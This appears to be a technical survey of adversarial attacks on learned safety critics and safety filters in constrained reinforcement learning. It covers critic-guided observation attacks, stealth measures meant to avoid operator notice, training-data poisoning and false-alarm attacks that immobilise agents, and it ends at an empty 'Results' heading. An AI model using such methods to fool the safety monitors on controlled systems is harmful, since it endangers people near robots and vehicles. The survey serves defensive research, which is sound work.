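# Attacks on learned safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning

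## Safety critics and how constrained agents use them

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how much future harm an action will cause. It is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers have built safety critics for walking robots, robot arms, drones and network controllers, so that the agent can pursue its task without falling, colliding or breaking things. The critic learns from data and takes input from the same sensors as the rest of the agent, so anyone who can tamper with the sensors or the data may be able to make its estimates wrong. The resulting damage depends on what the critic computes and which parts of the agent use its output.

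### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

At each time step, an agent observes the state s of its environment and uses a learned function, the policy π, to choose an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which marks a safety violation. For example, the cost could be 1 if a robot touches an obstacle at that step and 0 otherwise.

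Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons not to handle safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward, although keeping a single number would be simpler. First, designers can't know in advance what size of penalty will produce the level of safety they want. The agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Second, a fixed trade-off doesn't address violations during training, even if the final policy is safe. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a collision penalty of 100 may not stop an agent that expects to gain more elsewhere.

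The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary decision problem (states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states) with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. For a single cost c with limit d, the problem is

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

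where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy and J_C(π) the expected total cost. In both totals an event t steps ahead carries the weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a violation a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a violation now.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 200 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 25, because its average is 20. Benchmarks also use an average. *CRAX* (2026) sets a limit of 25 and counts a policy as safe when its undiscounted cost per episode, averaged over 128 evaluation episodes, is below that limit.

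### What a critic estimates

The kind of safety critic closest to the CMDP is the cost critic, Q_C(s, a). It estimates the discounted sum of costs that the agent will incur if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A companion function V_C(s) gives the same sum averaged over the actions the policy would itself choose, and the difference A_C = Q_C − V_C, the cost advantage, measures how much more dangerous an action is than the policy's usual behavior in that state. The sum from now on equals the cost of this step plus the discounted sum from the next step, which gives the Bellman equation of the cost critic:

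Q_C(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ Q_C(s′, a′) ]

Here E denotes the average over possible next states s′ and the policy's next actions a′. After each recorded step, the training algorithm computes the right-hand side of the equation using the network's own current estimate for s′, then moves the left-hand side toward the result. The critic can therefore learn before an episode ends, but an error in the estimate for s′ also spreads to s, and from there to earlier states.

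Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic for the probability of failure instead. They need only an indicator I(s) that equals 1 in a failure state, such as a fallen robot or a dropped object, and 0 everywhere else. Episodes end at failure, so there is nothing to add up, and the Bellman equation becomes

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

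The critic's value is 1 in a failure state. In any other state it is the discounted value of what comes next, so the output stays between 0 and 1. This output is a discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.35, and one that is certain to happen in twenty has a value of 0.12. The value also depends on which policy chooses the later actions. Data from early, unsafe policies would make even cautious actions look dangerous, because unsafe actions followed them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it has already screened the policy's actions.

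The reachability value comes from control theory, where Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding every state from which a system can no longer avoid failure. It starts from a margin function l(z), positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states; the distance to the nearest obstacle is a typical choice. (The letter z stands for the state, which in recent work is a compressed code learned from images.) The value V(z) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from z onward if it acts as safely as it can:

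V(z) = min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

Suppose a car has a margin of 0.9 now but is moving so fast that the best available action leads to a state with value −0.2. Then V = min{0.9, −0.2} = −0.2. The car has not hit anything yet, but no steering or braking can prevent a collision. Repeated updates with the undiscounted equation may not converge to a single answer, so learned versions add a discount factor γ and replace the right-hand side with (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(next z) }. Engineers train the discounted version with the same actor-critic algorithms as other critics, and *CrossSafe* (2026) calls the action-value form the "HJ safety critic".

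A high output from a cost critic or a failure-probability critic means danger, while a high reachability value usually means safety. But *λ-Reachability* (2026) writes the backup with a maximum where most papers use a minimum, so a high value there means danger. Whether an attack that "raises the critic's output" hides a hazard or creates a false alarm therefore depends on which critic and sign convention the paper uses.

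| Safety critic | What it estimates | Future behavior it assumes | High value means | A filter blocks the action when the value is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Discounted sum of costs | The current policy | Danger | Above the threshold |
| Failure-probability critic of Srinivasan and colleagues | Discounted chance of failure | The policy after screening by the critic | Danger | Above the threshold |
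| Reachability value | Smallest future margin | The safest possible actions | Safety | Below the threshold |

The assumed future behavior matters as much as the sign. If the current policy brakes too late, a cost critic gives a high estimate for a car approaching a wall, even when the car could still stop. The reachability value of the same state is positive, because a better policy would brake in time. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) draws a related contrast between CMDP methods, which bound expected cumulative cost and so provide safety on average, and reachability methods, which aim for safety at every moment.

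### The critic as a teacher

The usual way to train a policy under a cost limit is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. Training changes the policy so as to increase L. It raises λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below. Nobody can compute J_R and J_C exactly, so critics stand in for them. In the version that *SGPC* (2026) sets out, each policy update minimizes −Q_R(s, π(s)) + λ Q_C(s, π(s)) over stored states, Q_R being the reward critic. The policy moves in whatever direction the two critics jointly indicate.

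PPO-Lagrangian applies the Lagrangian method to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far a single update can shift the policy. PPO-Lagrangian is simple to add to existing code. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that the more elaborate method of Achiam and colleagues performed poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. *CRAX* still includes PPO-Lagrangian among its baselines.

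Bista gives an example of a drone that serves mobile users in a congested area, with λ = 4.0 and reward and cost advantages for three possible actions. The other numbers in this sample critic update are illustrative. The drone flies toward the crowded spot at high power and breaks its latency limit, so the cost of the step is 1. The critic's estimate of this action's future cost was 9.9, and its estimate for the next state and action is 10.0. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.0 = 10.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, from 9.9 to 10.0.

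The policy's usual behavior in this state has an expected cost of 8.6, so the cost advantage of the action is 10.0 − 8.6 = 1.4. Its reward advantage is 5.2, the best of the three. The combined advantage is the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, 5.2 − 4.0 × 1.4 = −0.4, and because this is negative the update makes the action less likely. Hovering with a moderate share of bandwidth scores 2.8 − 4.0 × 0.2 = 2.0. Flying to the charger scores 0.7 + 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.7, so on these numbers training pushes the policy hardest toward the charger, even though Bista's table marks hovering as the selected action and the charger as a fallback. (PPO-Lagrangian code normally keeps only V_C and estimates the advantages from the recorded costs, but it combines them in the same way.)

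If the critic's estimate in this example had stayed at 9.9, the combined advantage of flying to the crowded spot would have been zero. At 9.8, an underestimate of 2 percent, the advantage would have been +0.4, and the same update would have made the dangerous action more likely instead of less likely.

The agent updates the multiplier last. If recent episodes averaged a cost of 33 against a limit of 25, a step size of 0.05 takes λ from 4.0 to 4.0 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.4, and the value of the flight to the crowded spot drops to −0.96. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) has the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The multiplier update uses recorded costs rather than the critic's estimates. Because recorded costs also enter the critic's targets, anyone who falsifies them affects the policy through both the critic and the multiplier.

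Once training ends, the policy maps observations to actions without calling the critic, so the developer can delete the critic. The effects of the critic's errors remain in the policy. Lagrangian training also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within its limit at every step, and Bista warns that the policy may exceed that limit while the multiplier is still adapting.

### The critic as a gatekeeper

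A safety filter keeps using the critic while the agent acts. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that scores the state or the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when the fallback takes over. A learned filter uses a safety critic as its monitor, so the critic's output determines at every step whether the fallback takes over.

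Srinivasan and colleagues draw several candidate actions from the policy, discard those whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold, and sample from the rest in proportion to the probabilities the policy assigns them. If no candidate passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold sets how much risk the agent accepts. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 but crossed the bridge at 0.2.

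They also prove that every policy encountered while learning a new task stays within the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action the agent has experienced, and that the earlier training data cover whatever the agent meets later. They make these assumptions for the analysis but not for their experiments. An attacker who can shift the critic's output breaks the first assumption, so the proof no longer limits how unsafe the agent may become.

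Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use one critic both in a Lagrangian policy update and to reject actions while the agent gathers data. They train it to overestimate the chance of failure. The agent redraws up to 100 times to find an acceptable action, and if it finds none, it takes the least risky one it drew. The threshold tightens after an epoch with many failures and loosens after one with few. Bista adds that when a filter operates during training, the critic must learn from the action the agent executed, not the one the policy proposed. Otherwise it will attribute outcomes to actions the agent never took.

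A filter built on the reachability value looks one step ahead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, test one on a simulated robot arm that must lift a green block from between two red blocks without toppling either. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. A learned model of the environment predicts the state that the action would lead to.
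3. The critic computes the reachability value of the predicted state.
4. If the value is above 0.4, the robot executes the proposed action. If not, it executes the action of a separate safety policy, trained to keep the value as high as possible.

In theory, any positive critic value means that the robot can still avoid failure, but Nakamura and colleagues note that practitioners set the threshold above zero to allow for numerical error and delay. If the threshold is 0.4 and the critic returns 0.35, the filter blocks the action, but an upward error of just over 0.05 would let it through. A false-safe error occurs when the critic rates a dangerous action as safe. A false alarm occurs when the critic rates a safe action as dangerous and the filter overrides it unnecessarily. With a critic that estimates failure probability, the direction reverses, and a false-safe error requires an estimate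 that is too low.

The block task illustrates the harm both mistakes can do. The robot toppled a red block in 36 percent of 50 trials without a filter. With the reachability filter, it toppled one in 20 percent and completed the task in the other 80 percent. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter based on the failure-probability critic. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot toppled a block in 28 percent of trials and left the task unfinished in 4 percent. With a threshold of 0.05, it toppled a block in 22 percent and left the task unfinished in 70 percent. Lowering the threshold by 0.05 has the same effect as adding 0.05 to every output of the critic, so a uniform shift that small would be enough to keep the robot from finishing this task in most trials. Each setting had only 50 trials, but the jump from 4 to 70 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

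### Critics that read camera images

The early failure-probability and cost critics mostly took compact descriptions of the state as input, such as joint angles and positions. Many newer ones work from camera images through a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. An encoder compresses each image, often together with the robot's joint readings, into a vector z, the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A safety filter that computes its values on z is called a latent safety filter. Its advantage is that it can guard against failures no one knows how to write as a formula, such as a spill.

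In a hardware experiment, Nakamura and colleagues trained a safety critic to keep a robot arm from spilling candy while it handled an open bag. They recorded 1,300 trajectories, 1,000 of them random motion and the rest demonstrations with and without spills, and hand-labeled the images that showed a failure. They trained a world model on the recordings, then a classifier that separates failed latent states from acceptable ones. The classifier's output serves as the margin l(z). Finally, they trained the critic and its safety policy on sequences generated by the world model, so that the critic could learn about spills without the robot causing more of them. The resulting filter ran 15 times a second with a threshold of 0.3. Applied to a weak policy trained on unsafe demonstrations, it reduced violations by 63.6 percent.

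The critic can predict a failure before the classifier detects it. In one simulated sequence with the blocks, the critic's value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier reported failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Such a critic can be accurate on undisturbed images. Nakamura and colleagues tested an image-based critic on a simple simulated car, for which they could compute the right answer for every state. The critic rated 1.4 percent of the unsafe states as safe and 2.7 percent of the safe states as unsafe. They also caution that even a perfectly solved latent value gives assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, since the robot does its best to avoid failure in its own representation of the world.

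Designs differ in which part of the system is trained on the safety labels. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), some researchers freeze the world model and train a classifier on top of it, and others add the labels to the world model's training, so that planning and filtering share one latent state. Still others train a separate encoder on the labels alone and place it beside the world model. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter for a walking humanoid. The filter passes camera images through DINO, a general-purpose vision network with fixed weights, combines the result with the robot's body readings, and predicts upcoming latent states from the last three.

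All of these designs use a learned encoder, transition model, failure classifier and critic in sequence to decide whether to approve an action. A change to the camera image affects the encoder first, and a filter can distinguish only what the encoder preserves. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) also shows that a margin learned as a classifier produces values that saturate and then jump, so two nearly identical latent states may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

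## What counts as an attack on the critic

Papers use "critic attack" to mean three different things. An attacker may give the critic a false observation so that it misjudges the agent's current situation, use the critic to find a false observation that makes the policy act badly, or falsify the data from which the critic learns. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks partly by whether the attacker perturbs the state, the action, the reward or the model. This criterion doesn't separate the first two kinds of attack, which both perturb the state but differ in which network receives the false observation.

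### Which network reads the false observation

An attacker can deceive only a critic that runs while the agent acts. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) study safety filters that rely on a neural network to estimate a system's state from sensor readings. Their attacker slightly changes the readings to move the estimate as close as possible to a target state. An ordinary filter, which trusts the estimate, would then evaluate the proposed action for the wrong state. Rober and colleagues design their own filter to prevent this by checking the action against a range of states, which contains the true one as long as the attacker's change and the network's own error stay within known limits. The attack on an ordinary filter doesn't depend on errors in the critic's learning, since even an exact value function gives a misleading answer for the wrong state.

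In a critic-guided attack, only the policy reads the false observation. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Policy*, define their "Critic Attack" as the observation s̃ that solves

minimize Q_R(s, π(s̃)) over all s̃ within distance ε of s

The policy π takes the perturbed observation s̃ as input and outputs an action, which the reward critic Q_R scores in the true state s. The attacker follows the gradient of this score back through the policy to the observation. To cause constraint violations, the attacker instead maximizes the cost critic's score, Q_C(s, π(s̃)), as in the Maximum Cost attack from *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The critic in this formula receives the true state s rather than s̃, so the attack's success is evidence only about the policy, although Nguyen and colleagues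 conclude that both actor and critic are vulnerable.

Researchers have not always kept the two inputs separate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) notes that an earlier version of the attack scored the action in the false state, and reports that scoring it in the true state works better. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also holds the critic's observation fixed. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes an "environment attack based on the critic network", which lowers V(x), the critic's estimate of future reward from x. A low V(x) suggests that the agent is in a bad position if the attacker changes the environment, but if only the observation changes, V(x) is the value of a state the agent is not in, so it is a poor guide to what the policy's action will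 do in the true state.

Attacks that corrupt what the critic learns happen during training. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an attacker who falsifies cost signals, where "cost" means the agent's whole objective rather than a separate safety signal. They prove that, for one standard method of learning values, the resulting error is at most a constant times the size of the falsification. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a more direct example. In federated learning, several participants train models locally and a server combines them. The malicious participant trains one critic on poisoned rewards and sends it to the server. It also trains a private critic on the true rewards, which it uses to decide how to poison the first. Backdoors, which *PNAct* plants in constrained agents, are also introduced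 during training.

### Attacks that outlast the critic

After the developer of a PPO-Lagrangian agent deletes the critic, an attacker can no longer give the critic false information about the current state. Poisoning the critic also has to happen before the deletion, but its effect on the policy remains afterwards.

Deleting the critic gives little protection against an attacker who can watch the policy at work, because the attacker can use a different critic to guide the attack. PPO-Lagrangian doesn't need action-value critics, so Liu and colleagues had to train them for their attacks. The attacker doesn't need the agent's training data either. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* shows how to learn a new critic from recorded runs of the finished policy. On a simulated walking robot, an attack using the critic trained alongside the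 policy reduced the average reward only from 4,620 to 4,589, while an attack using the newly trained critic reduced it to 914. Nguyen and colleagues let their attacker observe the policy briefly in the test environment before training a critic, and this was the strongest of their four attacks.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. Some papers assume the attacker has this access to the policy but not to the critic. For that case, Nguyen and colleagues propose an "Actor Attack", which looks for the observation that changes the policy's output the most. An attacker with only query access can submit observations and record the actions the network returns, for example to train a substitute network and attack that.

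Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assume less. Their attacker prepares using 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior and an environment for the same task in which to train models, without sending the target any test observations. It then reads and alters the target's observations during operation. The recordings need not come from the target. Across 11 pairs of independently trained controllers, attacks using another controller's recordings caused a median of 1.03 times the cost of attacks using the target's own.

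The definition of the target also matters. Fan and colleagues define it as the complete deployed controller, including any processing after the policy, such as the speed filter in one of their driving tasks. The white-box attacks in their comparison use the policy's gradients and ignore that filter. White-box access to a policy is therefore not white-box access to a filtered agent, and an attack that succeeds on the policy may fail once a filter checks the policy's actions.

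The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. Most experiments apply it to each coordinate separately, so every number in the observation can change by up to ε. Fan and colleagues also test a physical robot whose policy reads 130 numbers. With ε = 0.1, the combined change can reach 0.1 × √130, or about 1.14, in Euclidean distance. Their budgets are in each task's raw units, so comparing ε across tasks doesn't show which attacker is stronger. The budgets range from 0.05 to 0.20 for a simulated car that drives in a circle, and from 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator.

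A budget also depends on where the attacker makes the change. On the physical robot, Fan and colleagues altered the observation after an encoder had compressed the camera image, which represents an attacker who has broken into the robot's perception software. They did not try to produce the same change by placing something in front of the camera, which could be much harder.

### Effectiveness and stealthiness

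Liu and colleagues measure an attack by what it does to the two totals in a constrained problem. Let ν be the rule that turns each true observation into a false one, and π∘ν the policy acting on the false observations. Then

effectiveness = J_C(π∘ν) − J_C(π)

stealthiness = J_R(π∘ν) − J_R(π)

An attack is effective if it adds any expected cost, and stealthy if it does not reduce expected reward. In a task where a car must drive fast without crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit, one attack raised the average cost per episode from 0.2 to 184.0 and the reward from 561 to 625. Its effectiveness is 183.9 and its stealthiness is 64.1.

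Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if it does not lower the agent's reward. Keeping the altered observation normal-looking is a separate requirement, which the perturbation budget is meant to meet. They argue that operators can easily monitor speed or progress toward a goal, while a safety violation may go unnoticed until a collision. They count only a loss of reward as suspicious because operators usually set a minimum for performance and seldom a maximum. Operators may therefore overlook a car that arrives early, though they would notice a late one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a two-sided definition, which would also treat a gain in reward as suspicious, would be stricter.

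Even the one-sided definition can be too strict in practice. In the driving simulator, the largest attack by Fan and colleagues raised mean cost from 0.01 to 11.93 and lowered mean reward from 256.5 to 246.7. The attack is not stealthy under this definition, but an operator might well overlook a 4 percent drop in reward.

Total cost can also understate damage, because episodes that end early leave less time for cost to accumulate. In a simulated drone task, as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 percent, so the total fell at the larger budgets. Fan and colleagues therefore report violations per step and early endings alongside the total.

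### False-safe errors and false alarms

An attack that makes an agent stop moving usually fails on both of Liu's measures, since it adds no cost and reduces reward, but it may still be what the attacker wants. The attacker must cause a false-safe error to hide a hazard, or a false alarm to stop the agent. The usual terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here. In a warning system, a positive is a warning, so a missed danger is a false negative. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) labels safe states 1, so a missed danger would be a false positive.

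Safety researchers tend to treat false alarms as less serious than missed dangers. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) notes that a system that always warns never misses a danger, so a useful system must also keep false alarms low. It still gives false alarms lower priority because an unnecessary warning might only be an inconvenience. That is reasonable if a person can dismiss the warning, but a safety filter overrides the policy automatically.

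Experiments on self-driving cars show that false alarms can make a car brake dangerously or keep it from moving. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulation by adding false points to the data from its laser distance sensor. A phantom obstacle close ahead made a moving car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, which could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. Another phantom kept a car stopped at a red light after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only from at least 15 meters away. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create phantom obstacles for a real car running Autoware, another driving system, and every successful attack triggered its stopping procedure. These false alarms came from obstacle detection, not a learned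 safety critic, but a filter that responds to danger by stopping would have the same weakness.

A filter can immobilize an agent if it rejects every action that would move the agent and the fallback is to stay put. The true state then stays the same, so the attacker can repeat the same false observation at the next step. Srinivasan and colleagues' rule is less prone to this because its fallback, the least risky candidate action, may move the agent.

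The critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately overestimates danger, so an attacker must change its estimate more to hide a real danger, but less to trigger a false alarm.

### A car half a meter from a wall

Suppose a car is 0.5 m from a wall. Its policy brakes if its distance reading is below 0.6 m. Its critic rates driving forward as too dangerous if its own distance reading is below 0.8 m, and the filter then brakes instead. The filter never blocks braking. The policy and the critic can have different inputs. Ju and colleagues, for example, give the critic only the safety-relevant part of the policy's input, or a transformed version of it. An attacker may therefore be able to falsify one reading and not the other.

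| False reading | Component that reads it | Policy proposes | Critic on driving on | Result | Result if the policy never brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | Policy only | Drive on | Blocks | Car brakes | Car brakes |
| 0.7 m | Critic only | Brake | Blocks | Car brakes | Car brakes |
| 0.7 m | Both | Drive on | Blocks | Car brakes | Car brakes |
| 0.9 m | Policy only | Drive on | Blocks | Car brakes | Car brakes |
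| 0.9 m | Critic only | Brake | Allows | Car brakes | Car hits the wall |
| 0.9 m | Both | Drive on | Allows | Car hits the wall | Car hits the wall |

When the car is 0.5 m from the wall, a false reading of 0.7 m makes the policy drive on, but the critic blocks that action whether it receives the false reading or the true one. A false reading of 0.9 m deceives either component. If only the policy receives it, the critic stops the car, and if only the critic receives it, the policy brakes anyway. Of these cases, the car hits the wall only when both receive the 0.9 m reading.

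If the policy never brakes, braking depends only on the critic. A false reading of 0.9 m at the critic then causes the collision, whatever reading the policy receives. If the developer has deleted the critic and the car runs on the original policy, a reading of 0.7 m at the policy is enough to cause the collision.

Without a filter, the attacker can cause the collision by deceiving the policy, which takes a change of 0.1 m. If a filter checks a policy that would brake, the attacker must deceive both the policy and the critic. If the policy relies on the filter for safety, the attacker only has to deceive the critic. In both cases with a filter, the change needed at the critic is 0.3 m. Deceiving both components is not much harder when they share an input, because a single false state estimate of 0.9 m deceives both the policy and an ordinary filter. The filter of Rober and colleagues would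 not rely on that estimate alone.

The example also assumes a fallback that works without sensors. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) hands control to a learned safety policy, which chooses its action from the latent state. If that state is wrong, the filter may correctly block the task policy's action but replace it with a dangerous one.

An attacker can cause a false alarm by deceiving either the critic or the policy. If the car is 1.0 m from the wall and has room to move forward, a reading of 0.7 m at the critic makes the filter brake, even though the policy proposes driving on. A reading of 0.5 m at the policy makes the policy itself brake. The filter makes the car harder to crash, but it also makes it easier to immobilize, because the critic has a higher threshold than the policy. Lowering the critic's reading by just over 0.2 m is enough, compared with just over 0.4 m for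 the policy.

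## Observation attacks guided by the critic

Researchers used critics to attack ordinary agents before they attacked constrained ones this way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* credits Kos and Song with the idea of using an agent's value function to search for a harmful false observation. Pattanaik and colleagues strengthened the search by taking several gradient steps. Their agents had a reward but no cost, so the attacker looked for the observation that would reduce the reward most, usually with the critic learned during training.

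*Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives a reason to guide an attack with a critic instead of the policy, although its own attack changes the environment rather than the observation. An attacker who looks only at the policy can make the agent choose a different action, but in many states any action is acceptable. A critic estimates the outcome over the rest of the episode, so its gradient points toward changes that affect that outcome.

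Liu and colleagues applied the method to constrained agents in 2022. Such agents have both a cost and a reward, and an attacker can train a critic for either. Attacks guided by either critic led the agent to violate its constraints.

### The Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks

The attacker's full problem is to find the rule ν, from true observations to false ones, that gives the largest expected total cost J_C(π∘ν). Liu and colleagues prove that a best rule exists and that it needs no randomness. Their proof treats the attacker as a second agent, whose action is the choice of a false observation and whose reward is the first agent's cost. Finding the best rule would mean solving this second learning problem, so in practice they choose each false observation separately:

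Maximum Cost: maximize E[ Q_C(s, a) ] over all s̃ within distance ε of s

Maximum Reward: maximize E[ Q_R(s, a) ] over all s̃ within distance ε of s

In both, the policy samples the action a based on s̃, and E is the average over the actions it might sample. As in other critic-guided attacks, the critic evaluates that action in the true state s. The search took less than 10 milliseconds per observation in an example from their training runs.

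These attacks are suboptimal because they choose one observation at a time. Q_C is calculated as if the agent will act on true observations after the current step, but the attacker will falsify the next observation too. A series of false observations that is dangerous only as a whole may therefore score low at every step.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues use random noise and two action-difference attacks. The plain version, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, needs no critic. It picks the false observation that moves the policy's action probabilities furthest from their usual values. The adaptive version chooses observations the same way, but attacks only in the most dangerous tenth of states, as ranked by the cost critic V_C.

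To see how the attacks differ, suppose a car is traveling at 0.98 where the speed limit is 1.00, and the attacker can shift its speed reading by up to 0.05.

| Speed reading | Action | Change from usual action | Q_C | Q_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Accelerate, 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 | 58 |
| 0.98 (true) | Accelerate, 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| 1.03 | Brake, −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 45 |

The Maximum Cost and Maximum Reward attacks both select the reading of 0.93 because it makes the car exceed the limit, which increases both cost and reward. The action-difference attack selects 1.03, which changes the action most but makes the car slow down safely.

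### Tempting policies

The Maximum Reward attack pursues the same goal as ordinary training. Liu and colleagues explain how this can work as an attack by defining tempting policies. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit d, and the optimal policy is the feasible policy with the highest reward. A tempting policy is any policy with a higher reward than the optimal one. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, because no feasible policy has a higher reward than the optimal one.

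A policy that acts on false observations behaves like a different policy, even though the attacker hasn't changed its weights. If the agent was optimal and the attack raises its reward at all, the combination π∘ν is a tempting policy, so its cost exceeds the limit. The attack is then effective and stealthy in the senses defined earlier, and the attacker doesn't need a cost critic to carry it out.

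Some constrained problems have no tempting policies because the limit is so loose that the most rewarding policy already meets it. The constraint then has no effect, and the designer could have used ordinary reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if tempting policies exist, the optimal policy's cost equals the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 and a supposedly optimal policy has a cost of 3 and a reward of 500. If the agent instead follows a tempting policy with a cost of 103 and a reward of 600 in a random 2 percent of episodes, the average cost is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 103 = 5, which is still allowed. The average reward rises to 502, so the original policy was not optimal. This argument requires an agent that can choose a policy at random at the start of an episode and remember the choice. An ordinary policy can't do this, but Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold in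 most environments anyway. Because an optimal policy's cost is already at the limit, any attack that adds cost pushes it over.

These proofs apply only to policies that are exactly optimal, which trained policies are not. In the experiments, the cost limit was 5, and in four of the six tasks the trained policy had an average cost of about 1.3 or less without an attack. Such a policy may be able to gain some reward without breaking the constraint. The proof for the Maximum Reward attack also requires that the attacker can raise the reward within the budget, but in two of the six tasks the attack lowered it.

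Liu and colleagues' tests of the opposite attack, Minimum Reward, give some support to the explanation. They tested it on four tasks. In one, where a simulated car runs between two boundaries, the attack lowered the reward from 561 to 497 and the cost to zero. The average cost did not exceed 1.2 in any of the four tasks, so an attacker who only wants to make a constrained agent perform badly may well leave it safe.

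### How much cost a false observation can add

A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in its input is easier to attack. Liu and colleagues measure this sharpness with a Lipschitz constant L. If the observation moves by a distance x, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most L times x. Let p_s be the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and C_m the largest cost a single step can have. If the attacker falsifies the observation in state s and never interferes again, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

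2Lε (p_s C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ))

The factor 2Lε bounds the total change in the action probabilities. The bracket bounds the cost that could follow any action. The current step contributes at most p_s C_m, and the later steps, at no more than C_m each, contribute at most γC_m/(1 − γ) in total after discounting.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p_s = 0.1, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99), or about 9.9. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which would make the bound about 19.9.

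Almost all of this bound comes from assuming that every later step may have the maximum cost. The calculation does not account for the fact that a good policy would often steer back to safety once it saw true observations again. Liu and colleagues take the p_s term to mean that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. That is sensible advice, but the formula barely supports it, because raising p_s from 0 to 1 raises the bound only from 9.9 to 10.0.

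They also don't measure L for the trained networks, and it could be far above 1. With L = 10 the bound is 99.1, barely below the largest possible total discounted cost, C_m/(1 − γ) = 100. The formula doesn't include the critic either, so it gives the same bound for random noise as for the best possible attack.

For an attacker who falsifies every observation in an episode, they prove a second bound for any policy that meets the limit d:

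J_C(π∘ν) ≤ d + 2LεC_m (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) (max p_s + γ/(1 − γ))

Here max p_s is the largest p_s of any state. With the same numbers, the right-hand side is d plus about 20,600, which is useless when the total can't exceed 100. Even with d = 0, the product Lε would have to be below about 0.0025 for the bound to rule anything out. The two bounds show that the damage goes to zero as ε or L does, but a designer can't use them to determine whether a particular agent is safe at a realistic budget.

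### Results on six tasks

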